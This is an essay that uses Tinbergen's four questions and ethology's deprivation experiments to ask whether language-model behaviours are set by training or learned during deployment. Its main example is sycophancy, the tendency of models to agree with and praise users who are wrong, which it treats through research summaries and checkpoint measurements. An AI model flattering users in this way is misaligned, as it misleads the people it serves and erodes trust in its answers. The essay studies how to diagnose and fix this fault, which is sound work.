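# Tinbergen's elimination method and the origins of AI behaviour: was it set by training or learned in deployment?

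## Tinbergen's four questions and how a language model acquires behaviour

The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen helped found ethology, the biological study of behaviour. He and his contemporaries wanted to know how much of an animal's behaviour depends on what happens to it during its life. One of their tools was the deprivation experiment, in which a researcher raises an animal without a chosen kind of experience and tests whether the behaviour still appears. A similar question arises with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model may flatter its users because of its training, or because of something it encountered after release, such as an instruction or a note saved from an earlier conversation. A counterpart to the deprivation experiment would be to remove features of the setting in which the model runs and see whether the flattery persists. No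 one appears to have described such a test for language models in Tinbergen's terms, so this one is a reconstruction.

### The four questions

Tinbergen (1963), in *On aims and methods of ethology*, tried to say what his science was about, because ethologists themselves disagreed widely on the matter. He also meant the paper as a tribute to his colleague Konrad Lorenz, who was turning sixty. He sorted the study of behaviour into four questions:

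- **Causation:** what in the animal and its surroundings produces the behaviour when it occurs?
- **Survival value:** how does the behaviour help the animal to survive and reproduce?
- **Ontogeny:** how does the behaviour develop within the life of one individual?
- **Evolution:** how did the behaviour arise over the history of the species?

The biologist Julian Huxley had already named causation, survival value and evolution as the major problems of biology. Tinbergen added ontogeny, which *Tinbergen's fourth question, ontogeny* (2010) describes as the fourth pillar of the 1963 paper. He asked ethologists to give "equal attention to each of them and to their integration". He had some reason to ask, since according to Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, they were then working mainly on causation and to some extent on ontogeny.

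An answer to one of Tinbergen's questions does not replace an answer to another. We can correctly explain a bird's song by what the bird learned and also by the history of its species. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine behaviour* that a complete understanding needs both explanations.

The questions overlap, though. Tinbergen called the classification "pragmatic rather than logical", and Taborsky makes this criticism most strongly about ontogeny. If ontogeny is the "change of behaviour machinery during development", then studying it also means studying causation at successive ages. Development also affects survival, and it evolves. Taborsky would rather treat ontogeny as a separate dimension along which biologists can ask all the other questions. The distinction is still a useful working tool, but because of this overlap, a question about where a behaviour came from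 tends to become a question about how it works.

### Four answers about flattery

Language models have a well-documented habit of agreeing with their users and praising them, even when the users are wrong. AI researchers call this sycophancy, and all four of Tinbergen's questions apply to it.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied causation in three small open models. They gave the models multiple-choice science questions, then repeated each question with an added line in which the user named a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly at first but now answered with the user's option. A language model computes its output in a series of layers, so the researchers could copy internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one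 layer at a time, and see where this restored the right answer. In the Llama model that they report most fully, the opinion began to have an effect at about layer 12, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information from one place in the text to another, carried the opinion. With those heads disabled, the model switched to the user's option far less often and still answered questions without an added opinion almost as well. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. When a user only asked "Are you sure?", a different group of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

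Tinbergen's question about survival value has to be adapted somewhat, since models do not breed. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a machine's behaviour spreads when it serves the people who build or use the machine, because developers copy what succeeds. Flattery fits that description. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people often prefer a well-written flattering answer, and adds that developers gain when such answers keep users engaged. The paper did not measure either effect, and this answer is the least secure of the four.

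Tinbergen's question about evolution concerns descent. Developers reuse one another's models, data and methods, and Rahwan and colleagues argue that old choices keep shaping new machines through this reuse. Tülu 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, began as a copy of Llama 3.1. Before Tülu's developers did any training of their own, Llama 3.1 already sided with the user in 72% of cases on a two-option test, where random choice would give about 50%.

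In terms of ontogeny, flattery had largely developed before the stage of training that most researchers had blamed for it. How to interpret this depends on what the stages are.

### What training sets

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to calculate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. The program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and calculates again. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to some target. Ordinary use does not change the weights, however many questions the model answers.

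Developers train a language model in stages, each with a different target. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It gains most of its knowledge and command of language this way, but at this point it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. The developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses. Next, in preference training, they collect pairs of responses to the same request, with a judgement of which is better, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In one common version, a second model learns to predict the judgements and supplies a score, or reward, for the first model to increase. Some developers add a stage in which the reward depends on something a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematical problem.

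Researchers have not settled how much behaviour the later stages of training create and how much they merely select. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, much of the assistant's manner was already available after pretraining.

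Measurements by Yang and colleagues lend this some support. Few researchers had checked whether flattery comes from preference training, though many thought it did, on the reasonable ground that people like being agreed with and reward it. Yang and colleagues took three models whose developers publish checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from different points in training) and gave every checkpoint three tests of flattery. In all nine combinations of model and test, the checkpoint that had learned only from text and examples scored at least 92% of what the same model scored after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

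The averages don't show how much results varied between tests and models. On a test of social flattery, which measures whether a model validates people who ask for advice, scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after training on examples, then changed little. On a test in which the user disputes a correct answer, the models abandoned that answer most often straight after pretraining, and less often after training on examples. OLMo 3's agreement with the user's opinions rose from 82% to 94% in the stage after preference training, when the rewards came from checkable answers. So "flattery" probably covers several habits with somewhat different histories. The models are small, with three to eight billion weights, and a large commercial assistant might have developed differently.

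### What a model meets in use

A model's context is everything it receives as input when it acts. In a chatbot, the context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally does not see. The context then includes the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the results of any tools the model has used, such as a web search.

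In in-context learning, information in the context changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. Suppose a user invents a code, shows the model five English words with their coded forms, and asks for a sixth. A capable model will often get it right, even though the code was not in its training data. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first large-scale demonstration of this ability. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) explains that the change happens as the input passes through the model's layers. Nothing remains in the model afterwards, so the user would have to show the code again in a new conversation.

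Stored memory gets around this. Software around the model saves notes as text and puts them back into the context later, so information from one session can affect the next. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island, with a file describing it as curious but no task, and ran thirteen copies for thirty hours each. Every hour the software wiped the conversation and restored the island to its initial state, keeping only the agent's own files. All thirteen began with the same weights, island and files, but they developed different habits. Twelve recorded a way of combining a jump with a movement. The thirteenth never did, never stood on a raised platform, and spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground. An ethologist watching from outside would call this development within the individual's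 lifetime, although no weights had changed. Random differences in word choice presumably led the copies to diverge, and their files then preserved the differences.

A developer can also change a system after release. It may put new weights behind the same product name, rewrite the system prompt, or alter the software's rules for saving notes. A user who finds an assistant more flattering in May than in April cannot easily tell which of these happened. Because new weights come from further training, a behaviour that first appears after release may still have been set by training.

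### "Development" in the study of machines

In 2019 Rahwan and 22 colleagues proposed a science of machine behaviour organised around Tinbergen's questions. They wanted researchers to study algorithms as ethologists study animals, by observing them and running experiments in the settings where they operate. This was partly because companies keep the code and data secret, and partly because even someone with the full code may be unable to predict what a system will do.

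Their account of development includes the engineer's design choices, such as how a network is wired or how fast it is set to learn, the choice of training data, and upgrades that designers send out after a machine is in use. It also includes the machine's own experience. Their examples are a trading program that learns odd short-term strategies from the market's response to its past actions, and shopping recommendations that adjust to a constant stream of customers' choices.

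This works well for their purpose of mapping a field. It does not separate behaviour set by training from behaviour learned in use, but there was less reason to do so in 2019. The trading program learns by the same kind of process throughout. With a present-day language model, by contrast, developers first alter the weights, and then information in the context alters what the model does with them.

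He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) adapted the four questions again, for researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems. Their question about development covers both the engineering methods by which a machine acquires its behaviours and how those behaviours develop over its "lifetime", for example through in-context learning. These two sources have to be separated before anyone can ask which of them produced a given behaviour. A behaviour is training-instilled if its content comes from training, even when it needs a cue to appear. It is deployment-learned if its content comes from information the model received during deployment. Whether training is more like an animal's upbringing or its inheritance is a further dispute.

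Several later writers have called for something like an ethology of language models. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A score based on results would rate them equally. They therefore want researchers to infer an agent's strategy from its sequence of actions, build environments that bring out differences between agents, and study agents in groups. They also repeat a warning from animal research that failing to detect a capacity does not prove its absence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model cannot show whether it believes something or merely accepts it for the purpose at hand, because the difference shows only when the situation changes. They propose demanding tests of behaviour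 across many settings, supported by internal methods. An online series of posts used the name *Large Language Model Ethology*, though its author was dissatisfied with the work and left about 80% of it unposted. These proposals deal mostly with what models do and under what conditions, and less with how models acquire a particular behaviour.

### Why the origin matters

The origin of a fault affects how developers should fix it. If the fault comes from training, every copy of the model has it, and the lasting fix is to change the weights. The stage of training matters too. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers who work only on preference training may not get rid of flattery, and that they should begin with the choice of data for pretraining and for the examples.

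A fault that a model learned in use may be fixable just by editing its memory files. After the thirty hours on the island, Cloos and colleagues set their agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and then altered the memory files. When they deleted the notes on a technique, the agent got worse at the goal that required it. Performance improved when they deleted a false belief from the notes. Retraining the model to correct that belief would have wasted money and might not have worked, since the note would still have been there for the model to read.

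Flattery could come from training or be learned in deployment. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) treats flattery caused by stored memories separately from flattery that arises inside the model, and imitates the internal kind by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity while it runs. Clearing the memory should reduce the flattery caused by memories but not the internal kind. Mistaking a trained fault for one learned in deployment is harder to notice, because an instruction can suppress the fault without removing it. A developer who adds "do not flatter the user" to the system prompt may well get blunter answers, but the tendency stays in the weights and can return in any product that runs the same model without that instruction.

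## The deprivation experiment and what Tinbergen concluded from it

Watching an adult animal rarely settles where its behaviour came from. In the breeding season the belly of a male stickleback, a small fish, turns red, and the males attack one another. A male might inherit a tendency to attack anything that is red underneath, or he might acquire it when young, since the father who guards his nest also has a red belly. The attack would look the same in both cases. Early ethologists used the deprivation experiment to distinguish between them.

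### How the experiment works

To test whether a stickleback learns to attack by seeing red-bellied males, the experimenter raises one from the egg out of sight of any such male, but gives it the food, light and clean water that any stickleback needs. Once the fish is adult, the experimenter shows it a red-bellied rival, or a dummy with a red underside, to give it an occasion to attack. Sticklebacks raised this way do attack, so they can't have learned to do so by seeing red males earlier in life.

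Ethologists also called these Kaspar Hauser experiments, after a young man who claimed to have grown up in a darkened room.

The method suits birdsong well. A researcher keeps a young bird out of earshot of its own species and records what it sings the following spring. The outcome varies by species. *Captive Rearing Experiments Confirm Song Development without Learning* describes five captive spotted antbirds. Two grew up in silence and three heard only the song of another species. On a combined set of acoustic measurements, the songs of all five fell within the range of wild spotted antbirds. The sample is small, but the songs of a close relative formed a separate cluster on the same measurements, so the match was more than a vague similarity.

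Cowbirds gave a different result. *Atypical Song Reveals Spontaneously Developing Coordination between Multi-Modal Signals in Brown-Headed Cowbirds* reports that isolated males sang too few sounds, sang abnormal ones, or put them in the wrong order. They kept these songs in their second year, so immaturity did not explain them. After one male had lived with normally raised cowbirds for two years, his song had acquired the usual structure.

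Zebra finches show that a song can have more than one source. According to *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages*, finches raised in isolation improvise songs that vary more than wild songs and contain longer, more repetitive syllables. Young finches that learn from one of these isolates copy its number of repetitions if that number is within the normal range and reduce it if it is too high, so their songs end up closer to wild song than their teacher's. A young finch evidently needs to hear an adult, but it also learns with some bias of its own, which isolation alone would not have revealed.

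### From "appears without it" to "innate"

The early ethologists concluded that a behaviour was innate if an isolated animal still performed it normally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* gives the example of a songbird that sings the typical song of its species without ever having heard it.

The evidence concerns only one experience, so a researcher who draws a conclusion about the whole origin of the behaviour has to assume that the bird could have learned the song only by hearing it, and that whatever an animal does not learn is innate. Many ethologists seem to have found the second assumption natural. *Ethology (1964)*, an account from the time, reports that Lorenz's writings gave many readers the impression that all behaviour was either innate or learned, with no overlap and no third category. *The instinct concept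 of the early Konrad Lorenz* explains that Lorenz believed experience does not modify instinctive behaviour patterns or make them more flexible, and that he never gave up a strong distinction between the innate and the learned.

The ethologists also had evidence besides isolation experiments. They pointed out that instinctive movements have a stereotyped form, that a suitable stimulus sets off the whole pattern at once, and that animals sometimes perform these movements with no stimulus. Differences in such movements between species also tended to match differences in anatomy. At a meeting in Paris in 1954, Lorenz cited flies whose heads had failed to emerge when they hatched, but which still made head-cleaning movements where the head should have been. The flies could hardly have learned to do this. Lorenz and his colleagues therefore treated "innate" as a theoretical claim with several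 kinds of support, of which the deprivation experiment was the most direct.

### Lehrman's objection

Daniel Lehrman, an American psychologist who studied dove behaviour, attacked this theory in 1953. He objected that the deprivation experiment shows only that the animal did not need whatever the experimenter had removed to develop the behaviour. An isolated animal still grows up in an environment, and some of the conditions that remain may shape what it does.

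In the Paris discussion, reprinted in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024), Lehrman considered the young bearded tit, which performs a display before it has grown the feathers that the movement shows off. He agreed that nobody could insist on learning as the explanation. But he did not accept that the display must therefore come ready-made from a centre in the brain, because no one knew enough about the muscles, nerves and sensations of that part of the bird. He told the meeting that isolation gives information about the "non-relevance of some kinds of experience", but does not show at what level of the body, or at what age, the supposed innateness arises.

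The German ethologist Otto Koehler defended the experiment at the same meeting. He argued that if several isolated animals all behave alike, the behaviour must be hereditary, and he mentioned birds that had gone completely deaf and still sang the full song of their species. Deafness rules out more than a quiet room does, since a deaf bird can't hear even itself. The argument from similar behaviour is weaker, because animals raised in identical cages share their surroundings as well as their heredity, and either could explain why they behave alike. Kohn observes that Koehler also left aside the cases in which Lehrman and his former supervisor, Theodore Schneirla, had found that experience affected the behaviour of isolated animals. Schneirla gave the meeting a possible example of such experience. An insect that lives alone still has the glands of its species, and its own secretions can stimulate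 it.

An experiment that Tinbergen and Lorenz did together in the 1930s later turned out to have this weakness. They moved a cardboard shape above young birds. It resembled a short-necked, long-tailed hawk in one direction and a long-necked, short-tailed goose in the other. Tinbergen was then more inclined than Lorenz to regard the fear of hawks as innate. Konner (2021), in *Nine Levels of Explanation*, reports that Schleidt and colleagues settled the question with turkey chicks in 2011. The chicks gradually stopped fearing what they saw often, so they could be afraid of the shape in either direction, depending on which was common in their surroundings. They may well inherit some tendency to crouch or flee when a shape passes overhead. But which shape frightens them depends on what has already flown over, and keeping hawks away would not have controlled for that.

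### What Tinbergen wrote in 1963

Tinbergen published *The Study of Instinct* in 1951, and it opens with the aims of a causal study of innate behaviour. Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, describes the book's model as a built-in system of motivation that worked like a hydraulic mechanism. Critics objected that the model had little basis in physiology and that the book assumed innateness, and Tinbergen later conceded much of this. Kohn attributes part of this change of view to Tinbergen's friendship with Lehrman, which began after the dispute.

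By the time of his 1963 paper setting out the four questions, Tinbergen had adopted Lehrman's objection. In the paper he discussed two results, both of which he accepted. Sticklebacks that have never seen their father's red belly still attack red rivals as adults. Young pigeons make incomplete flapping movements that look like practice but contribute nothing to the development of flight. Ethologists had described both behaviours as innate. Tinbergen thought this unhelpful and even wrong, since in each case "only one out of various environmental effects was excluded". Calling both behaviours innate obscures which experience the experimenter removed. The stickleback experiment ruled out an effect of seeing red bellies, but the fish might still need to practise fighting. The pigeon experiment ruled out an effect of rehearsing the movement and left open what the birds need to see.

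Tinbergen wrote that "the conclusion can only be formulated correctly in negative terms" (p. 424). The researcher should name the aspect of the environment that proved to have no influence and claim nothing more. He called it "heuristically harmful" to apply the word "innate" to behavioural characters on the basis of different kinds of elimination (p. 425), meaning that the label sends research in the wrong direction. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had similarly argued in 1922 that calling a behaviour instinctive only raises the question of how the animal acquired the instinct.

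By 1963, Tinbergen thought that deprivation experiments had ruled out only particular parts of the environment, never the environment as a whole. If a researcher goes on to remove a second part and a third, the correct conclusion is still negative and only lists more parts that have been ruled out. The rule commonly attributed to Tinbergen, that researchers may call a behaviour innate once they have ruled out the environment, fits the earlier ethology of the 1930s and 1940s and is roughly the outlook of his 1951 book.

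Tinbergen still argued that some behaviour is under strong internal control, and Konner quotes several passages to this effect from the same paper. A young gannet has to jump off a high cliff, and it would be in trouble if it had to learn to fly the way people learn to write. A territorial male may need to recognise rivals in his first breeding season. Tinbergen also wrote of "hereditary behaviour 'blueprints'" that differ between individuals and populations. For evidence he turned to genetics and to research on how nerves grow. He objected to drawing a positive claim about heredity from a deprivation experiment. Konner would keep a softened idea of instinct, but he acknowledges that Tinbergen's wording seems to rule out calling any behaviour innate.

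Tinbergen put the emphasis on *characters*, and the choice of word mattered because some ethologists held that "innate" can describe a difference between two animals even if it cannot describe a single animal's behaviour. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had illustrated the idea in Paris by setting light to a piece of paper. Paper needs oxygen to burn, but a burning sheet and an unburnt one beside it both have oxygen, so the difference between them is due to the match. In the same way, he said, the difference in behaviour between a young sparrow and a young duck depends on their genes. Schneirla accepted the comparison up to a point, but added that the preparation of the paper and the state of the air also matter.

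Haldane's distinction helps explain why a deprivation experiment reveals so little about heredity. The experimenter compares animals that had an experience with animals that did not, to find out whether the experience affects behaviour, but does not vary the genes. Showing that a genetic difference changes behaviour requires comparing animals with different genes and the same upbringing.

### Lorenz's reply: where the information comes from

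Lorenz answered his critics in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965). He gave up the claim that a whole behaviour can be innate and applied the word to information instead. Many behaviours fit the world remarkably well, and he wanted to know how that fit came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with calluses. A woman whose work rubs her palms develops hard skin there, and its position contains information about where the rubbing occurred. An ostrich hatches with calluses already in place where its legs will later press on the ground. Since nothing has rubbed them yet, the information must have come from the ostrich's ancestors through natural selection, which favoured birds with hard skin in the right places.

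Lorenz recognised only these two sources, the history of the species and the life of the individual, and he thought biologists had a duty to trace each way an animal fits its environment back to one of them. He used the deprivation experiment to do this. A growing stickleback, he wrote, needs oxygen, small crustaceans to eat, light, detailed images on its retina and millions of other conditions. None of these contains the information that a rival is red underneath. If a fish grows up with all of them but never sees a red belly, and still attacks one when it is tested, it did not get that information from its surroundings. Lorenz concluded that the fish's information about its rival is "fully innate".

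This is a better argument than the one Lehrman attacked. The experimenter only has to block every route by which one particular piece of information could arrive, and does not have to remove the whole environment, which nobody could do, or deny that the environment is necessary. The argument also allows a single behaviour to draw on both sources.

Experiments by Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, which Lorenz recounts, show why that is useful. Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised rats that had never handled a solid object. He removed their tails because he had noticed that rats without nest material would practise nest building on their own tails. When he gave them paper strips, they ran out, grabbed the strips, carried them back, heaped them in a circle and patted the inner wall. Slow-motion film showed no difference between these movements and those of experienced rats. But the inexperienced rats sometimes patted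 the air about an inch above a few strips lying flat on the floor, whereas experienced rats wait until the heap is high enough to pat. The rats could produce the movements without experience of objects but needed that experience to fit them together, so neither "innate" nor "learned" is a good description of nest building as a whole.

The weak point in the argument is a condition that Lorenz himself stated. The experimenter can ignore the countless other influences on a growing animal only if "quite sure" that none of them could pass on the information in question. The experiment itself cannot provide that certainty. Such certainty seems reasonable for the stickleback, because it is hard to see how oxygen or crustaceans could teach a fish about red bellies. For the young birds under the cardboard hawk, the relevant influence was the birds they ordinarily saw overhead, and researchers took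 decades to settle how much that mattered.

Inherited information need not be in the genes either, although Lorenz naturally assumed in the 1960s that it was. A water flea that detects chemical traces of predators grows defensive armour. Biologists have since found that her offspring grow it too, even if they detect no predators, because she passes on a chemical signal as well as her genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lorenz's definition would make the offspring's armour innate. An experimenter who raised the young in predator-free water would correctly find that they had not acquired the information in their own lifetimes, but would be wrong to credit it to natural selection acting on their ancestors, because their mother had detected predators herself.

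### When the behaviour fails to appear

Lorenz warned against concluding that an animal normally learns a behaviour just because an isolated animal fails to behave normally. In a passage quoted in Senchuk's *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (1986), he wrote that a stickleback might fail to attack for two reasons unrelated to learning. While trying to withhold information, the experimenter may have withheld "building stones" that the fish needed to develop properly. Or the test may have lacked a stimulus that normally triggers the behaviour.

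Vision provides clear examples of missing building stones. Konner reports that if researchers close one eye of an infant rhesus monkey for a week during its first six months, nerve fibres from that eye fail to connect with cells that normally respond to both eyes, and the monkey permanently loses its depth perception. Suppose the monkey then failed to avoid a steep drop in a test. It might be ready to avoid drops but unable to see how deep this one was, so the failure would not show that monkeys learn from experience to avoid drops.

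A missing trigger is easier to correct. If a stickleback ignores a motionless dummy, the experimenter can try one that moves, but there is no obvious point at which to stop trying other triggers.

The cowbirds show how hard a failure can be to interpret. Isolation deprived them of both the songs and the company of other cowbirds, and the male who recovered got both back at once. Hearing the songs was probably what mattered, but his recovery does not prove it. For songbirds in general, the case for learning rests on other evidence, such as the extreme accuracy with which young zebra finches imitate an adult's song.

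Lorenz therefore thought that if the behaviour appears, the experimenter can conclude that the information behind it is innate, but that its absence does not show that the animal normally learns it. Lehrman and Tinbergen would have objected to the conclusion about innateness, while inferring learning from the behaviour's absence is dubious on anyone's view.

Lorenz also saw that even a success could mislead, because an animal might learn during the test itself. Suppose the first dummy an inexperienced stickleback sees is red on its underside. The fish might inherit only a readiness to attack red things, and learn "in a flash", from this one encounter, that the red belongs below. Its later preference for red undersides over red backs would then come from the experiment. An experimenter can guard against this by giving different fish different first dummies, because a fish that first sees a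 red back should then learn the opposite preference. Senchuk notes that the worry only partly undermines the experiment as Lorenz saw it, because the response to red would still count as innate even if the fish learned where the red belongs.

### The chick and the red spots

Senchuk tried to show that the experiment can go wrong even when the researcher avoids all these mistakes. His example is imaginary but based on a real argument about how chicks come to peck.

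Lehrman had drawn attention to a suggestion that the chick begins to learn pecking inside the egg, where its beating heart pushes its head up and down. Lorenz replied, at first as a joke, that this would require an "innate schoolmarm". Pecking is useful for picking up food, but the chick meets no food until it hatches, and a heartbeat contains no information about food. If the chick does learn to peck from its heartbeat, an inherited mechanism must ensure that it learns the right thing. Lorenz later wrote that the joke had rebounded on him, because he and the other early ethologists had never asked why learning usually improves an animal's behaviour rather than making it worse. He concluded that animals inherit mechanisms that guide their learning, and the schoolmarm became a serious part of his theory. He accepted that an embryo can learn in the egg, and he regarded what it learns there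 as information from the genome that reaches behaviour by a longer route.

In Senchuk's example, red spots appear on the inside of an eggshell. The embryo learns to peck at them, and after hatching it pecks at small red seeds because they look similar. Lorenz could say that an innate schoolmarm is at work, and that this behaviour is innate even though the chick learned it. But Senchuk adds that the spots form only when the temperature outside the egg stays within certain limits. If it gets too hot or too cold, the chick never learns to peck at small red things.

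If a researcher begins the experiment at hatching, she keeps the chick away from anything small and red, then offers it seeds. It pecks at once, and she concludes that the pecking is innate. But the chick learned it before hatching, partly because of the weather. If she begins earlier and removes the spots with harmless radiation, the hatched chick does not peck at seeds, and she has no evidence that the behaviour is innate. Yet it may still be innate on Lorenz's account of the schoolmarm. Her conclusion depends on when she starts, and neither starting time leads her to a correct one.

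Lorenz's defenders could try to distinguish two ways of learning in the egg. A chick that hears its mother through the shell learns her song from the song itself, so its later response to her is not innate. But the spots have no causal connection with seeds, so pecking might still count as innate. Senchuk replies that there could easily be a connection, because the temperatures that produce the spots might also be the ones at which red seeds and insects are plentiful. In that case the embryo has indirectly encountered the conditions that its pecking suits. Learning doesn't require contact with the real object anyway, since a teacher can prepare children for lions with a picture.

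Senchuk admits that the example is far-fetched, and claims only that it is possible. That is enough to show that the experiment can lead researchers to call a behaviour innate when it isn't. It doesn't show that this happens often, and he argues that no one could find out how often, since the deprivation experiment was supposed to be the one indisputable way to rule out learning. That seems too pessimistic, because researchers can look inside the egg and begin the deprivation earlier.

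Gilbert Gottlieb's experiments on ducklings, which Konner describes, are the nearest real case. Newly hatched mallards and wood ducks respond to the call of a mother of their own species. Gottlieb found that ducklings develop this response only if they have heard their own voices or those of their siblings. Keeping the mother away from the eggs would not reveal this, and the response would still look like a perfect instinct. Lorenz might have called the duckling's voice an innate schoolmarm, and Konner is content to call the response instinctive, because every normal duckling grows up with the sounds it needs. Lehrman would have stressed that the response depends on experience. They could all have agreed about what Gottlieb found, but they disagreed about which part of it the word "innate" should describe.

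The ducklings also suggest why the spotted eggshell is a problem for Lorenz's rule that the experimenter must block every source of the information. He can fairly answer that an experimenter who starts at hatching has broken the rule, but she could follow it only if she already knew about the spots. Hardly anyone would think to look for a lesson about seeds on the inside of an eggshell, or to silence a duckling to find out how it recognises its mother.

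### A list of unnecessary experiences

Tinbergen's negative conclusions hold despite these difficulties because they are so narrow. Sticklebacks can come to attack a red-bellied rival without having seen one before, pigeons can fly without having practised, and spotted antbirds can sing their species' song without having heard it. These statements remain true whatever biologists later discover about genes, glands or eggshells. A careful series of deprivation experiments produces a list of experiences that an animal did not need in order to develop the behaviour.

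Each item on the list has to include the conditions of the experiment, above all the age at which the deprivation began. For Senchuk's chick, it would be true that chicks do not need to see red objects after hatching, but false that they do not need to see red objects at all. Researchers also cannot simply add the items together. Suppose a researcher raises one duckling away from its siblings, and it responds normally to its mother's call because it has heard itself. The researcher then silences another duckling but leaves it with its noisy siblings, and it also responds normally. Hearing themselves and hearing their siblings are now both correctly on the list of experiences that ducklings do not need. Yet a duckling that misses both will not develop the response, and the researcher will discover this only by removing both from the same bird.

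## Where training ends and deployment begins

An experimenter who isolates a young bird has to decide when the isolation should begin, and the example of the imaginary chick with red spots inside its eggshell showed how much can depend on that decision. Hatching is an obvious starting point for a bird, but a language model has several possible ones. Its developers design a network, fill it with random numbers, train it in stages, release it, and often train it again. Anyone who asks which behaviours a model already had when it entered use has to decide which of these steps came before its life and which are part of it.

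### Three ways to match a model to an animal

Suppose a chatbot writes fluent French, opens its answers with praise, and calls its user Marta because her name is in a saved note. Which of these habits an early ethologist would have called innate depends on what we count as the model's inheritance.

The simplest choice is to treat the released weights as inheritance and everything after release as experience. All copies of a model start with identical weights, as identical twins start with the same genes, and talking to a copy does not normally change its weights. If the praise comes from the weights, the chatbot's French and its praise are both innate, and it acquired only the name after release.

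In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) make an argument that supports this choice, though they were addressing a different dispute. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language from scratch, so they must be born with some of it. Some researchers reply that language models acquire grammar from text without any inborn grammar, so perhaps children can too. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro object that a model in training does not learn in the relevant sense. They define learning as gradual change that depends entirely on outside exposure, and evolution as blind variation followed by selection over many generations. They think training belongs with evolution.

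On their account, the population is all the values the weights could take. The random starting values provide the first variation, each small adjustment acts as a mutation, and selection favours whatever predicts human writing best. They estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years of non-stop reading to get through GPT-3's training text, which is too long for training to resemble a childhood. If they are right, a trained model should start deployment with something like the grammar that Chomsky attributes to infants. It should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data, but have trouble with an invented one that breaks the universal rules of grammar.

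Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's point about scale is fair, but the mechanism of evolution fits training less well. In evolution, many individuals vary at random and some leave more offspring than others. In training there is usually one set of weights, and a program calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, so the changes are hardly random. The comparison is weaker still for the later stages of training. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro liken training on human judgements to sexual selection, but this training rewards some responses and so makes them more frequent, which looks more like their own example of learning within a lifetime, a rat in a maze.

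Their essay also provides the basis for a second comparison. They call a network's architecture, which includes how the layers are arranged and how the program cuts text into pieces, a "digital genome", because it limits what training can produce without determining it. If the architecture and the random starting weights are what the model inherits, then all of training belongs to the model's lifetime. This matches the usual description of a model as learning from its data, and Rahwan and colleagues likewise counted the choice of training data as part of a machine's development. It also fits the word "genome" better, because an architecture normally stays the same throughout training, whereas a species' genes change as it evolves.

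By this comparison, almost nothing that interests users is innate. The same network trained on Japanese text would have written Japanese, so the chatbot acquired its French, and it acquired the praise and the name too. Only some limits and leanings are innate. For example, a model that receives words in multi-letter pieces may have trouble counting the letters in a word, whatever text it is trained on.

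The third possibility is to treat pretraining as evolution and later training as development. No one seems to have defended this at length, but there is a reasonable case for it. Pretraining takes in far more text than the later stages, and many products can start from the same pretrained model, as Tülu 3 did from Llama 3.1. Later training varies from product to product and looks more like an upbringing, with examples to imitate and rewards for doing well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving more of this later training. A model's French would then be innate and its manners as an assistant acquired. Flattery would be both, since Llama 3.1 already tended to side with its users before Tülu's developers trained it further.

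Each of these comparisons suits some question, but the elimination test can use only the boundary at release. The test keeps the weights fixed and removes things from the setting in which the model runs, so it can separate the effects of the weights from the effects of the deployment setting. It cannot separate pretraining from preference training, because both changed the same weights. Doing that requires comparing checkpoints, as Yang and colleagues did.

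The test requires only a particular set of weights to start from, so we can use the boundary at release without believing that training resembles evolution. We do better without the word "innate", which would suggest that training had given the model a fixed nature.

### The source of a behaviour's content

Lorenz studied animal behaviour by tracing where the information in it came from, and the same approach works here. The content of a behaviour is what distinguishes it from other behaviours, such as what the model does and what it responds to. A behaviour is training-instilled or deployment-learned depending on where that content came from. Elicited behaviour is training-instilled behaviour that appears only when a cue in the context triggers it.

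One way to find the source of a behaviour is to imagine changing the suspected source. If the name in the note had been Ingrid, the chatbot would have called its user Ingrid, so the name came from the note. Marta's message, by contrast, elicited the chatbot's French but did not teach it the language. The chatbot may write French only when Marta does, but a differently worded message would have produced French just as good.

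Whether a behaviour is "present in the weights" doesn't tell us whether it came from training or deployment, though people often use this as a shorter criterion for calling it trained. If the phrase means that the weights make the behaviour possible, it covers everything a model does. The chatbot could not have used the note about Marta unless training had already taught it to read English and act on what it reads. If the phrase means that the weights store the behaviour, it still doesn't tell us how the behaviour got there. Weights that someone updated last night from a day's conversations now store things the model met in use.

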